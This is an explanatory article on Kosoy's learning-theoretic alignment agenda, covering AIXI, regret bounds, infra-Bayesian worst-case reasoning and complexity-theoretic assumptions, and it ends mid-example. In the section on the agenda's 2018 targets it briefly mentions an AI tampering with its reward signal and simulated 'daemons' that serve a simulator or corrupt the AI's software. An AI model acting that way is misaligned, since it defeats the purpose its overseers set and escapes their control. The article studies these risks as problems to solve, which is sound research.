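# The learning-theoretic alignment agenda: what it demands of a solution, what it has proved, and how it rates its own progress

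## What is the learning-theoretic agenda, and what ideas does it build on?

The learning-theoretic agenda (LTA), led by Vanessa Kosoy, is a research programme in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. It aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Researchers could use such a theory to model an AI design and its surroundings, and prove that the design is aligned within that model. Any remaining doubt would be about the model's assumptions, which people can check. Nobody has yet produced such a proof for a realistic system.

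In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) compares the proofs she hopes for with those of cryptography. A provably secure protocol won't protect a user whose password is their birthday. Similarly, someone would still have to verify that the assumptions of an alignment theorem hold in the machine as built, perhaps with help from physics or cognitive science. Kosoy thinks this is much better than relying on a series of heuristic steps, any of which may be wrong or hide an unstated assumption. She also thinks experiments alone are not enough, because without a theory it is very hard to know whether a result carries over to a larger system or a different algorithm.

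The name comes from statistical and computational learning theory, the mathematics of how much data and computation a learner needs. Other researchers have tried to base a theory of agents on other fields, such as proof theory, and "agent foundations" is the umbrella term for all this work. In a December 2023 interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy described the LTA as one approach within agent foundations. The LTA starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, and from the theory of reinforcement learning (learning by acting and collecting rewards), and tries to supply what they lack.

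### People and dates

Kosoy came to the subject by accident, through papers by Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber on general AI, and at first worked on it in her free time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, later began to fund the work. Her closest collaborator is Alexander Appel, who writes under the name "Diffractor" and has developed much of the theory of how fast the agenda's agents can learn. Gergely Szűcs has used one of its frameworks to interpret quantum mechanics. Marcus Ogren reviewed the 2023 article in draft and edited the recordings of Kosoy's lectures. Several contributors came through MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers where Kosoy has been a mentor. They include Hanna Gabor, who worked on how several agents might bargain, and Ali Cataltepe, who worked on accounting for running time in one of the agenda's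 formal languages.

The main dates, most of them from the list of posts on Kosoy's forum profile, are these:

- 2018: Kosoy set out the agenda in an essay.
- November 2021: she published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents as part of the physical world.
- September 2022: ALTER, a nonprofit where Kosoy directs AI research, announced a prize for work on the agenda.
- April 2023: she restated the agenda as a list of problems and research directions.
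- October 2023: she advertised an agent foundations track at MATS. Her video lectures followed a year later.
- May 2024: she released an analysis of learning in a simple infra-Bayesian setting.
- April and June 2025: two further papers on learning theory appeared, the first with Appel as lead author.

Kosoy and Appel now work as the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), with Kosoy as research lead. She is also a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, and says her doctoral research is the same as her work at CORAL.

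Infra-Bayesianism is only one part of the agenda, but people often take it for the whole, and Kosoy gives this confusion as one of her reasons for writing the 2023 article. It is a theory of agents whose hypotheses only partly describe the world, and who plan for the worst case those hypotheses allow. The article numbers eighteen research directions. Infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning is the third, and others concern the theory of deep learning or a numerical measure of how far a system behaves like an agent. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy lists CORAL's current priorities, which include learners that exploit the way the world is made of parts and agents that reason about their own computations. She mentions infra-Bayesianism only under a further heading, on situations with many agents. The confusion is understandable, because the alignment protocol she proposes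 also uses infra-Bayesian ideas throughout.

### A slot machine with two levers

A slot machine with two levers can illustrate most of the agenda's basic vocabulary. A player pulls one lever per round, for a fixed number of rounds, and sees what it pays. The player is the agent, the machine is the environment, each pull is an action, and each payout is a reward. (In general, an agent also receives observations that are not rewards, such as a camera image.) A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. For example, the player could alternate between levers, or stay with one until it fails to pay and then switch. A utility function assigns a number to every way things could go, according to how much the agent values it. The player's utility is presumably the total payout, but an agent could value something else.

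Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook *Bandit Algorithms* opens with a player who has pulled each of two levers five times. The left lever has paid $4 on average and the right $2, and ten pulls remain. The left looks better, but five pulls are weak evidence, and each further pull of the right lever costs money if the left really is better.

Suppose the player now knows that one lever pays $1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, but not which is which. The two possibilities, "left is better" and "right is better", form the player's hypothesis class. The prior is the weight each gets before the first pull, say 0.5. The player then uses Bayes' rule to revise the weights after each pull. One win on the left lever raises the weight of "left is better" from 0.5 to 0.6, and a second raises it to about 0.69.

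Suppose the left lever is in fact better and the game lasts 100 rounds. A player who knew this would pull left every time and expect $60. A player who alternates expects 50 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.4 = $50. The $10 difference is the alternating player's regret. A player can do better by trying each lever ten times, then staying with whichever paid more often and tossing a coin if they tie. The ten pulls on the right lever cost an expected 10 × 0.2 = $2. The player also has about a 19% chance of settling on the worse lever, which would cost a further $16 in expectation over the other 80 rounds. The expected regret is therefore 2 + 0.19 × 16, or about $5.

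Learning theorists care most about how regret grows. If the game runs for a million rounds and the player still experiments for only twenty, the chance of error stays at 19%, and regret grows in proportion to the length of the game. A good learner has sublinear regret, meaning that the average regret per round falls towards zero. A regret bound is a theorem that sets an upper limit on regret for every environment in a stated class. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári, when a machine's levers pay either 0 or 1 with fixed, unknown probabilities, some policies keep worst-case regret to the order of √n after n rounds, and no policy can improve on that order.

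A bound of this kind also limits the sample complexity, the amount of data a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. If regret over n rounds is at most √n dollars, the average regret per round is at most 1/√n dollars. That is at most ten cents after 100 rounds and one cent after 10,000.

Having enough data doesn't help a learner that can't process it. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. A player can easily keep two tallies, but if the payout depended on the last 50 pulls, a table with one entry for each possible sequence would need 2<sup>50</sup> entries, more than a thousand trillion, which no player could fill in.

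The slot machine problem does not involve planning, because pulling a lever does not change what the levers offer later. In reinforcement learning more generally, an action can lead to a new situation with different choices and rewards. The agenda needs this more general setting because it concerns agents that make long-term plans and may make irreversible mistakes.

### AIXI

The player could write down both hypotheses about the machine, but an agent in the open world has no such list. Hutter proposed that the agent consider every computable environment and favour the simple ones.

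The measure of simplicity comes from algorithmic information theory, which MATS's *Agent Foundations* page names as one of the agenda's two main sources of tools. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, in some fixed programming language. A sequence that alternates between left and right a million times has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself. Switching to another language changes the complexity of every object by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages.

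The Solomonoff prior uses this to weight hypotheses. A program ℓ bits long gets weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another starts with 1/1024 as much weight. The prior is a formal version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

AIXI combines this prior with planning. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) presents it as an agent that acts in cycles up to a final cycle m. In cycle k it chooses

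$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, U is a universal computer, and q is a program that might be running the world. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would answer these actions with exactly these observations and rewards. Programs that contradict what the agent has already seen drop out, and this does the work of Bayes' rule. The square bracket holds the reward still to come. The alternating maxima and sums are the planning: pick the best action, average over what the world may send back, pick the best action after that, and so on to the end.

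Hutter's paper calls AIXI likely the most intelligent general-purpose agent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, places Universal AI, the theory to which AIXI belongs, at the far end of the continuum of machine intelligence and calls it theoretically well understood. In *Announcing AIXI Labs*, the founders of a new research group say they believe that long-running reinforcement learners converge towards some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, though they grant that the claim needs more rigour.

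Kosoy is less satisfied with AIXI, which she calls a simplistic model of ideal agency. She frames the agenda's foundational problems as gaps and weaknesses in it. The most obvious is that no computer can run it. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, some of which take enormously long to run and some of which never finish, and no general procedure can determine which. The number of hypotheses alone would not rule AIXI out, as she explained to Petillo, because efficient algorithms exist for learning environments with a modest number of states, even though exponentially many such environments are possible. Even if a computer could run AIXI, it would not be safe. It would pursue whatever utility function its builders had supplied, and finding the right one is itself a hard problem.

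### Good on average, or good in every world

Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI is optimal only on average over its prior. A small change to the slot machine example shows how little this can guarantee in a particular world. The left lever now always pays 50 cents. The right lever also pays a fixed amount every time, and the player assigns a 99% probability to that amount being nothing and 1% to its being a dollar. The game lasts 50 rounds. The player could never touch the right lever, or could try it in the first round and stay with it only if it pays.

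| Policy | Regret if right pays nothing (99%) | Regret if right pays $1 (1%) | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never try the right lever | $0 | $25 | $0.25 |
| Try it once | $0.50 | $0 | about $0.50 |

The Bayes-optimal policy is never to try the right lever, because that has the lowest average regret. But in one of the two worlds, this policy forfeits half of the available money, and the player never finds out. Testing the right lever once gives up 25 cents on average but caps the regret at 50 cents in either world.

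Kosoy wants the second kind of guarantee, which statisticians call frequentist. It requires the learner to approach the best possible performance in every environment of a class. One of her reasons is that an agent lives in only one universe, and a good average over many imaginary ones does not explain why it should do well in that one. A Bayesian could reply that if 1% was the correct probability, the player who ignored the right lever made no mistake, but this reply depends on the prior, and AIXI's prior is only weakly justified.

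The software paper *AIXIjs* (2017) restates a theorem by Laurent Orseau and Jan Leike. If the class of environments includes every computable one, then no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal. In at least one environment, the agent keeps falling short of the best policy however long it runs. At some point it judges its current policy good enough and expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains, like the player who leaves the right lever alone.

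A result by Leike and Hutter is more damaging. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, one can build a "dogmatic" prior around any computable policy, even a foolish one. This prior still covers every computable environment, but it gives great weight to the hypothesis that any departure from the policy brings zero reward forever. An AIXI with this prior follows the policy as long as it expects more than some small amount of reward from doing so. It therefore never collects the evidence that would correct it, yet it is still optimal by the definition.

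It is also impossible to guarantee good results in every computable environment. Suppose an agent faces a machine with two levers, and its first pull fixes its choice permanently. In one world, the left lever gives endless payouts and the right lever gives none, while in another world the reverse is true. No policy does well in both worlds, so an achievable guarantee must cover a narrower class of environments or accept less than the best result.

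## What does the agenda say a solution must achieve?

No agent can do well in every computable world, so a theory of agents has to aim for a weaker guarantee. Kosoy starts by choosing a desideratum (a property that a satisfactory theory or protocol must have) and then looks for algorithms that satisfy it. In her 2018 essay, she treats an algorithm mostly as a tool for proving that an agent can meet the guarantee. The algorithm might develop into a practical design, but she is willing to discard it.

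In the slot machine example, someone who starts from algorithms might take the rule "try each lever ten times, then stay with the better one" and try to improve it, perhaps by raising ten to twenty. Someone who starts from desiderata would first ask for sublinear regret on every machine whose levers have fixed payout probabilities. No fixed number of trials achieves this, but a player who keeps trying both levers, less and less often, can. The exact schedule hardly matters, since it is needed only to show that the demand is reasonable.

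A regret bound can also serve as an alignment guarantee. If the reward measures what people want, a bound on lost reward limits how far the agent falls short of what they want. In the protocols Kosoy has in mind, programmers don't have to write the correct reward into the agent first, a requirement that would make the guarantee of little use. The agent has no direct access to the true reward and must learn about it from people, but the bound still counts every loss by that reward.

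Kosoy ultimately wants a quantitative theory of risk that estimates how likely an AI is to be misaligned. Some of the inputs would have to come from outside mathematics, such as from brain research, the study of evolution or experiments with weak AI, and the AI's design should be reliable even with cautious error margins on those inputs. She allows heuristics that make the AI more capable, as long as they don't undermine any assumption behind the risk estimate. If one of these heuristics fails, the AI is weaker than its designers hoped but still aligned.

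She also puts the question of how much data an agent needs before the question of running time, which she divides into two stages. An algorithm is "weakly feasible" if its running time is polynomial in the number of hypotheses. This is still a very loose requirement, because there are 2<sup>50</sup> possible descriptions only 50 bits long. "Strongly feasible" algorithms run in polynomial time even though the hypothesis class is that large. In 2018, Kosoy knew of guarantees at this level only in narrow settings, such as worlds with few states.

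### The targets of 2018

The 2018 programme was to rest on a universal theory of reinforcement learning, with guarantees so strong and general that meeting them could define intelligence. For this, Kosoy wanted to repair four faults in AIXI. The first was traps, the irreversible mistakes that make a regret bound over all computable worlds impossible. The second was "Cartesian duality", which means that AIXI reasons as if nothing in the world could alter its program, although a burglar could break into a robot's computer and rewrite the robot's program. The third, which she called "irreflexivity", was that AIXI considers only computable worlds but is not computable itself, so it has no guarantee in a world that contains another AIXI. The fourth was that AIXI seemed to fail on puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if it foresees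 that the player will not take a second box containing a thousand dollars.

The theory also needed a natural prior with three properties:

- A learner that uses it can achieve sublinear regret with a feasible amount of computation.
- It ranks hypotheses by how simple they are to describe.
- It covers a very broad range of worlds, as the Solomonoff prior does, though less broad.

On top of this foundation, Kosoy wanted protocols through which an AI could learn what people value. People might write their values down formally or supply a reward signal, explain them in ordinary language, or act on them while the AI watches. She considered a fourth possibility, working out values from a complete description of a person's brain, mainly useful for thought experiments. Every route has difficulties. An AI that works for a reward signal has an incentive to tamper with it. An AI that learns by watching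 can misread people who are less capable than it is. For example, if someone turns down a chance to win $100 by beating Garry Kasparov at chess, an AI that could beat Kasparov can't tell whether the person expects to lose, doesn't want the money or objects to chess.

The agenda also aimed to protect against "daemons", harmful agents that the AI simulates while reasoning. For example, the AI might take seriously the hypothesis that a distant superintelligence is simulating its surroundings, and then act to suit the simulator. Kosoy expected ordinary regret bounds to deal with daemons that work through the AI's normal outputs. Other daemons might exploit the hardware or corrupt the software from inside. She proposed guarding against these by running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but this could make the AI too slow to compete with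 unsafe ones.

Kosoy put self-improvement last and gave it low priority because the idea that an AI could rapidly improve itself had little rigorous support. She suggested treating harmful self-modification as another kind of trap.

### The list of 2023

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy organises the foundational work around five problems.

1. Computational resource constraints: the theory must cover agents that a real computer could run. This excludes even versions of AIXI that are computable but hopelessly slow.
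2. Frequentist guarantees: the agent must approach the best achievable performance in every environment of a suitable class, despite traps, "password guessing games" and nonrealizability (the true world not being among its hypotheses). Kosoy also wants guarantees for several agents that interact, where traps and nonrealizability are especially troublesome.
3. Value ontology: an agent must be able to care about things it never observes, such as how many people suffer from malaria.
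4. Cartesian privilege: the agent should judge the simplicity of a theory by its description of the physical world. AIXI instead judges it by how simply the theory relates AIXI's own actions and observations.
5. Descriptive agent theory: researchers should be able to work out which systems are agents and what those agents want, even when the agents are as imperfect as people.

Password guessing was a new item. A world can be simple to describe but take very long to learn. For example, a random 20-bit password takes only 20 bits to write down, but guessing it by trying one password after another takes about half a million attempts on average. A regret bound that depends mainly on how simple the world is would therefore be too low to achieve.

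The table shows what became of the earlier targets.

| In 2018 | In 2023 |
|---|---|
| A natural prior with three properties | Part of problem 1, with four conditions |
| Traps | Part of problems 1 and 2 |
| Irreflexivity | Nonrealizability, part of problem 2 |
| Cartesian duality | Cartesian privilege, problem 4 |
| Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles | No longer a separate problem |
| Imperfect rationality, as part of value learning | Problem 5, in a more general form |
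| Value learning protocols | Outside the five problems, in the applied part of the agenda |
| Daemons | Not among the five problems |
| Self-improvement | Not among the five problems, but part of research on agents that reason about their own computations |
| No separate entry | Value ontology, problem 3 |

Some of these changes go beyond names. "Cartesian duality" was mainly about an agent that wrongly thinks the world can't reach its program, while "Cartesian privilege" is about an agent that puts itself at the centre of its theories. Kosoy dropped the decision puzzles as a separate item because she came to see them as cases of nonrealizability. She explained to Petillo that an agent can't simulate a predictor that is simulating the agent, so it can't have a complete model of the world it is in. The agenda now also requires more explicitly that, for every hypothesis in the prior, a computer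 can find a nearly optimal policy in reasonable time.

### Why expected utility is not on the list

AIXI maximises expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Philosophers and economists have long argued about whether rational agents must do this, but Kosoy labels the question a "nonproblem". The best-known defence of maximising expected utility is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if they were maximising the expectation of some utility function. One condition excludes circular preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and who pays a cent for each swap to a drink they prefer, can start with tea, pay three cents and end up with tea.

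Kosoy regards such theorems as evidence and doesn't think a watertight proof is possible. She gives more weight to the fields that researchers have built on expected utility, including game theory and control theory. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* answers the objection that people are irrational by arguing that people who learn about their irrational habits tend to change them, unless the stakes are too small to bother. This suggests to her that the habits come from limited information, limited computation or noise, rather than from what people fundamentally want. She also suspects that much of the research on irrationality doesn't replicate.

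Kosoy accepts some departures from the standard rule of maximising expected utility. One is quantilization, in which an agent chooses at random among its best options instead of always taking the top one. Another is infra-Bayesian worst-case planning. She argues that researchers can rewrite both as expected utility maximisation, with worst-case planning treated as a game against an adversary. This supports her view that the old mathematics will remain useful, but it helps less in choosing between the rules, because very different agents all maximise expected utility in some sense. She challenges critics to produce a better alternative or a concrete problem that expected utility can't handle.

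### Does every gap in the theory matter?

Kosoy argues that even abstract problems such as Cartesian privilege matter for alignment, because any fundamental gap in our understanding of agency is a gap in alignment. An AI that lacks some feature of agency nobody understands is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs. If the AI has that feature, it works in a way its designers don't understand and is probably misaligned, because human values are a small target and designers who don't understand something so important are likely to miss.

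The claim about weak AIs depends on what the AI is for. Kosoy pointed out to Petillo that a harmless AI is easy to make, since a program that does nothing is harmless. She wants one that can defend people against dangerous AIs, which requires sophisticated models of the world and long-term plans. Someone who hopes to prevent dangerous AIs by law wouldn't need such an AI, though Kosoy thinks regulation can only buy time. The claim also assumes that great capability requires every fundamental feature of agency. This is plausible for learning from limited data, but less obvious for caring about things the agent can't observe.

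A different objection to the claim about misalignment is that engineers often build things that work before anyone can explain them. Kosoy acknowledges that deep learning is an example. In reply, she draws on a distinction between capability and values from the alignment researcher Nate Soares. She argues that enough trial and error in the open world will eventually produce capable agents, because capability helps with almost any task, but that no similar pressure leads towards human values in particular. If this is right, the fact that people can build capable systems without a theory is little reason to expect that they can align them without one. But her argument depends on this informal claim about how AI development goes. It also doesn't help in deciding which gap to close first, which is a serious limitation if time is short.

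Petillo suggested the opposite approach of collecting data about the systems people use, looking for patterns, and revising the theory whenever it fails. Kosoy answered that a trend can hold until behaviour changes abruptly, and by then it may be too late to revise the theory. She added that algorithms are mathematical objects, so researchers can study them without experiments. She thought it plausible that mathematics, together with existing scientific knowledge of the world, could answer all the relevant questions.

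Deep learning complicates that last suggestion. Theorists have proved that training a neural network is intractable in general, even when the network could represent the right answer exactly, yet in practice networks often learn very well. The real world presumably has helpful structure that the theorems omit, and researchers learned how much it helps by building networks. Kosoy wants to combine theory and experiment, and argues for putting extra effort into theory because it has fallen behind.

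These requirements presuppose that a mathematical theory of intelligence exists. Kosoy conjectured in 2018 that it does, and that intelligence is a more natural concept than Rococo architecture, for which she said nobody expects such a theory. One reader objected that the human brain looks like a collection of tricks that evolution found by trial and error. Kosoy replied that humans evolved to survive in prehistoric surroundings and then landed on the Moon, which would be very surprising if each trick worked for only one kind of problem. A middle position in the discussion was that intelligence might consist of many tricks, each useful for a fairly broad range of tasks, which would explain the Moon landing without any simple core. Kosoy found this plausible, but guessed that only a few of the tricks would matter for coarse questions, such as whether an algorithm runs in polynomial time.

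### Conjectures as assumptions

Kosoy would accept alignment proofs like those in cryptography, which usually rest on unproven assumptions. Cryptographers usually prove that anyone who could break a code could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable. Kosoy's 2018 standard was that every mathematical assumption should be either proved or supported by considerable evidence, like the prominent conjectures of computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require.

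The comparison with cryptography is imperfect. A cryptographer can define a successful attack exactly, while the agenda still needs a definition of an aligned agent. Users can also replace a code after someone breaks it, but humanity may get only one attempt at a powerful AI, which is partly why Kosoy wants such high standards.

In October 2026, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a prominent conjecture in complexity theory, turned out to be false. It concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any assignment satisfies the whole list. Checking every assignment takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps. According to ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, every algorithm needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps for some fixed c greater than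 zero, so better algorithms could lower the exponent only so far.

OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October. The next day came Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found on 16 October with no human input. Both companies produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is

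$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The fraction log log n/√(log n) eventually falls below any fixed c, which is why ETH is false, but it falls extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored, it equals 1 at 65,536 variables and reaches one half only at 2<sup>256</sup>. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses. No computer could store such a puzzle, so the discovery makes no practical difference to solving 3-SAT.

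Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, reports in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that Anthropic also refuted two other conjectures, about how fast a computer can find three numbers that sum to zero or the shortest routes between all points of a network. OpenAI, however, proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. Gasarch had believed all four conjectures, including ETH, and scores himself one out of four.

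Gasarch's post includes notes from about two years earlier on why he believed them. His reasons for believing ETH were the many failed attempts to find a faster algorithm and his own opinion. He had a further reason to believe P ≠ NP, the more famous conjecture that some problems are hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. He wished for a comparable theorem supporting ETH. Fortnow had also been cautious. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), he called the Unique Games Conjecture and a stronger version of ETH "quite strong" assumptions that nobody could be completely confident in. His caution was justified, since one is now a theorem and the other is false, but it would not have helped anyone choose between them.

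The refutation does little damage to the agenda's existing mathematics. Kosoy's claim that planning in a world with traps is intractable relies on P ≠ NP, which remains open. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture even strengthens one of her research directions, in which she hopes to find the best approximation to ideal planning that an efficient algorithm can achieve. Her models for this work include results that were derived from the conjecture and now depend only on P ≠ NP. The theorems that other researchers derived from ETH have lost their support, but their conclusions may still be true, as Fortnow's post points out.

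A prominent conjecture can have little evidence for it except failed attempts to refute it. An alignment proof that assumed ETH would have lost its basis in a day, even though no real computer had become better at 3-SAT. One remedy is to assume less. Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with a weaker conjecture, that for some c between 0 and 1 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in the order of 2<sup>n<sup>c</sup></sup> steps. The new algorithms are not close to refuting it. Another remedy is to make assumptions about problems of realistic size, which would suit Kosoy's wish for numerical estimates of risk.

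AI also changes how much evidence failed attempts provide. A conjecture that today's AI systems have tried and failed to refute would have a better record than ETH, which survived 27 years of human effort. It could still be false, since Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's system solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it worked on for a large release in October. An alignment proof would also need assumptions about people and hardware, which nobody can test by searching for an algorithm.

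### Four grades of support

The agenda's own claims range from proved theorems to suggestions, and four labels keep them apart.

- A theorem in a paper has a full proof in a research paper. Kosoy's 2024 analysis of an infra-Bayesian version of the slot machine problem contains theorems of this kind.
- A theorem proved in a forum post also has a full proof, but on a site such as the Alignment Forum, where it has usually had less specialist scrutiny. Much of infra-Bayesian physicalism belongs here.
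- A stated conjecture is a precise mathematical claim without a proof. ETH was one, and its precision is what made a refutation possible.
- An informal idea is not yet precise enough for anyone to prove or refute. Kosoy's argument that every gap in the theory matters is an example, as is her suggestion that deep learning algorithms may already learn with the kind of prior she is looking for.

These labels apply to a claim only within its mathematical model. For example, a theorem that assumes a world without traps can be correctly proved and published, yet give no assurance about an agent that can make an irreversible mistake, such as falling off a cliff.

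## How can an agent reason about a world its models do not contain?

An agent in the open world can't have a hypothesis that fully describes that world. To use a hypothesis, the agent has to compute a good policy for it, so each hypothesis must be much simpler to compute than the agent itself. But the world contains the agent, other agents like it and perhaps larger computers. A faster computer doesn't solve the problem, because it also makes the agent harder to model. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, Kosoy presented infra-Bayesianism as her and Appel's way of dealing with this problem, called nonrealizability.

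Bayesian learning has a strong guarantee when the truth is among the hypotheses. Suppose a forecaster gives the true hypothesis a prior weight of 1/1024 and is scored by log loss, a standard penalty for assigning a low probability to what happens. However long it continues, its total loss will exceed that of someone who knew the truth by at most 10 bits, because 1024 is 2<sup>10</sup>. If the forecaster gives the truth no weight, the bound is infinite. It will still do nearly as well as its best hypothesis, but that hypothesis may be of little use. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, theorists understand this weaker kind of guarantee well for prediction but much less well for agents, whose actions affect what they see.

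One attempted workaround gives every agent access to a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about what other agents with the same device will do. But many reflective oracles are possible, and all the agents must use the same one, so in effect someone has to design the agents together.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

Suppose a forecaster is predicting a binary sequence in which every second digit is 0 and the others come from a process far more complex than the forecaster. If the forecaster models the sequence only as flips of a coin with a fixed bias, it will settle on the overall frequency of 1s and never predict the zeros with confidence. An incomplete model specifies that every second digit is 0 and leaves the other digits open. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), represent such a model as the set of all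 probability distributions that fit the pattern. The true distribution belongs to this set, even though it is too complex for the forecaster to write down.

Kosoy developed this idea in a 2017 paper, *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models*. It generalised logical induction, a method that treats probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no simple trading strategy can make unlimited profits. By 2018 she was trying to extend incomplete models from forecasting to reinforcement learning. When she and Appel (the "Vanessa" and "Diffractor" of the 2020 posts) tried to write up the results, the mathematics didn't work. Kosoy then found a more general theory that did, and they published it after five months of work. Most of the ideas and theorems were hers, and Appel wrote the text and filled in the proofs.

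The simplest hypotheses in the theory use credal sets, which are closed, convex sets of probability distributions. "Closed" means the set includes its boundary, so a payout probability between 0.4 and 0.9 could be exactly 0.4. "Convex" means that if two distributions are in the set, so is every mixture of them. This is reasonable because someone who can't rule out either of two coins also can't rule out that a hidden coin toss chose between them. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which distribution in the set is correct, meaning it doesn't assign each distribution a probability of being the correct one.

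A Bayesian can sometimes learn partial patterns too. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that a version of Solomonoff's method learns to predict a computable part of a sequence even if the whole sequence is uncomputable. This result covers the example of the zeros. However, the method is itself uncomputable, and the theorem applies only to deterministic patterns; they left extending it to patterns that involve chance as an open problem. Kosoy lists this line of work as an alternative to infra-Bayesianism, but doesn't see how it could reproduce her results on Newcomb's problem.

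### The worst case for two levers

Suppose lever B pays $1 with probability exactly 0.5. Lever A pays $1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9. That probability may change from round to round, and the agent has no reason to favour any value in the range.

| Action | Expected payout if A's probability is 0.4 | Expected payout if A's probability is 0.9 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull A | $0.40 | $0.90 | $0.40 |
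| Pull B | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

An infra-Bayesian agent pulls B. It follows the maximin rule, which means that it finds the lowest expected utility each policy could have and chooses the policy for which this is highest:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mu\in\Lambda(\pi)}\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[U]$$

Here U is the utility function and Λ is the hypothesis, which the theory calls a law. A law takes a policy π and returns the set of distributions over histories that the policy could lead to. Appel and Kosoy imagine an adversary, Murphy, who sees the policy and picks the worst distribution from that set. A Bayesian who considered every value from 0.4 to 0.9 equally likely would expect 65 cents from A and pull that lever instead.

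If A in fact pays with probability 0.9 in every round, the agent that pulls B earns 40 cents less per round than it could have. That is its ordinary regret, but its infra-Bayesian regret is zero. Infra-Bayesian regret is the best worst-case value that any policy has under the law, minus the worst-case value of the agent's policy. Always pulling A has an infra-Bayesian regret of 10 cents per round, because its worst case is 40 cents and the agent could have secured 50 by pulling B.

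The standard is harder to meet when the agent has more than one hypothesis. Suppose it also considers a law on which A's probability never falls below 0.6. Under this law, A guarantees 60 cents, so always pulling B has a regret of 10 cents per round. A good learner needs low regret under both laws. It can achieve this by pulling A for a long warm-up period, staying with A while its average payout remains above 55 cents, and switching permanently to B if the average falls below that. If the second law is correct, the average will almost certainly stay high enough. If only the first is correct, the agent earns about 55 cents per round until it switches and 50 cents afterwards, apart from a possible loss during the warm-up. If A in fact pays 90% of the time, the agent keeps pulling A.

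An infra-Bayesian agent can give its laws ordinary prior weights, and so combine probabilities with Knightian uncertainty. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), which Appel and Kosoy now recommend in place of their own introduction, covers when such an agent learns. If any policies can learn a countable class of laws, then policies that are optimal for a prior giving every law nonzero weight also learn it. This theorem, proved in a forum post, doesn't show how fast the agent learns, which requires the regret bounds in the next section.

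In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small working agent of this kind. In one experiment, the first lever's probability of reward lay between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always pulled the second lever, and its worst-case regret was lower than that of the Bayesian agents. But those Bayesian agents started out certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second lever. The experiment shows that a Bayesian's choice can depend on an arbitrary prior, but not that infra-Bayesian agents generally do better. The agent also had only one law, so it would have stayed with the second lever however often the first one gave a reward.

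### How the agent updates

A Bayesian agent updates by discarding what didn't happen and rescaling the remaining probabilities. Doing this separately to every distribution in a credal set can make an agent abandon a good plan. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate the problem with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then calls "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two worlds it is in. In the "copy" world, it earns 1 for calling what the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In the "reverse" world, it earns 0.5 for either call if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for calling "tails" and 0 for calling "heads".

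| Policy | Copy world | Reverse world | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always call "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Call what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

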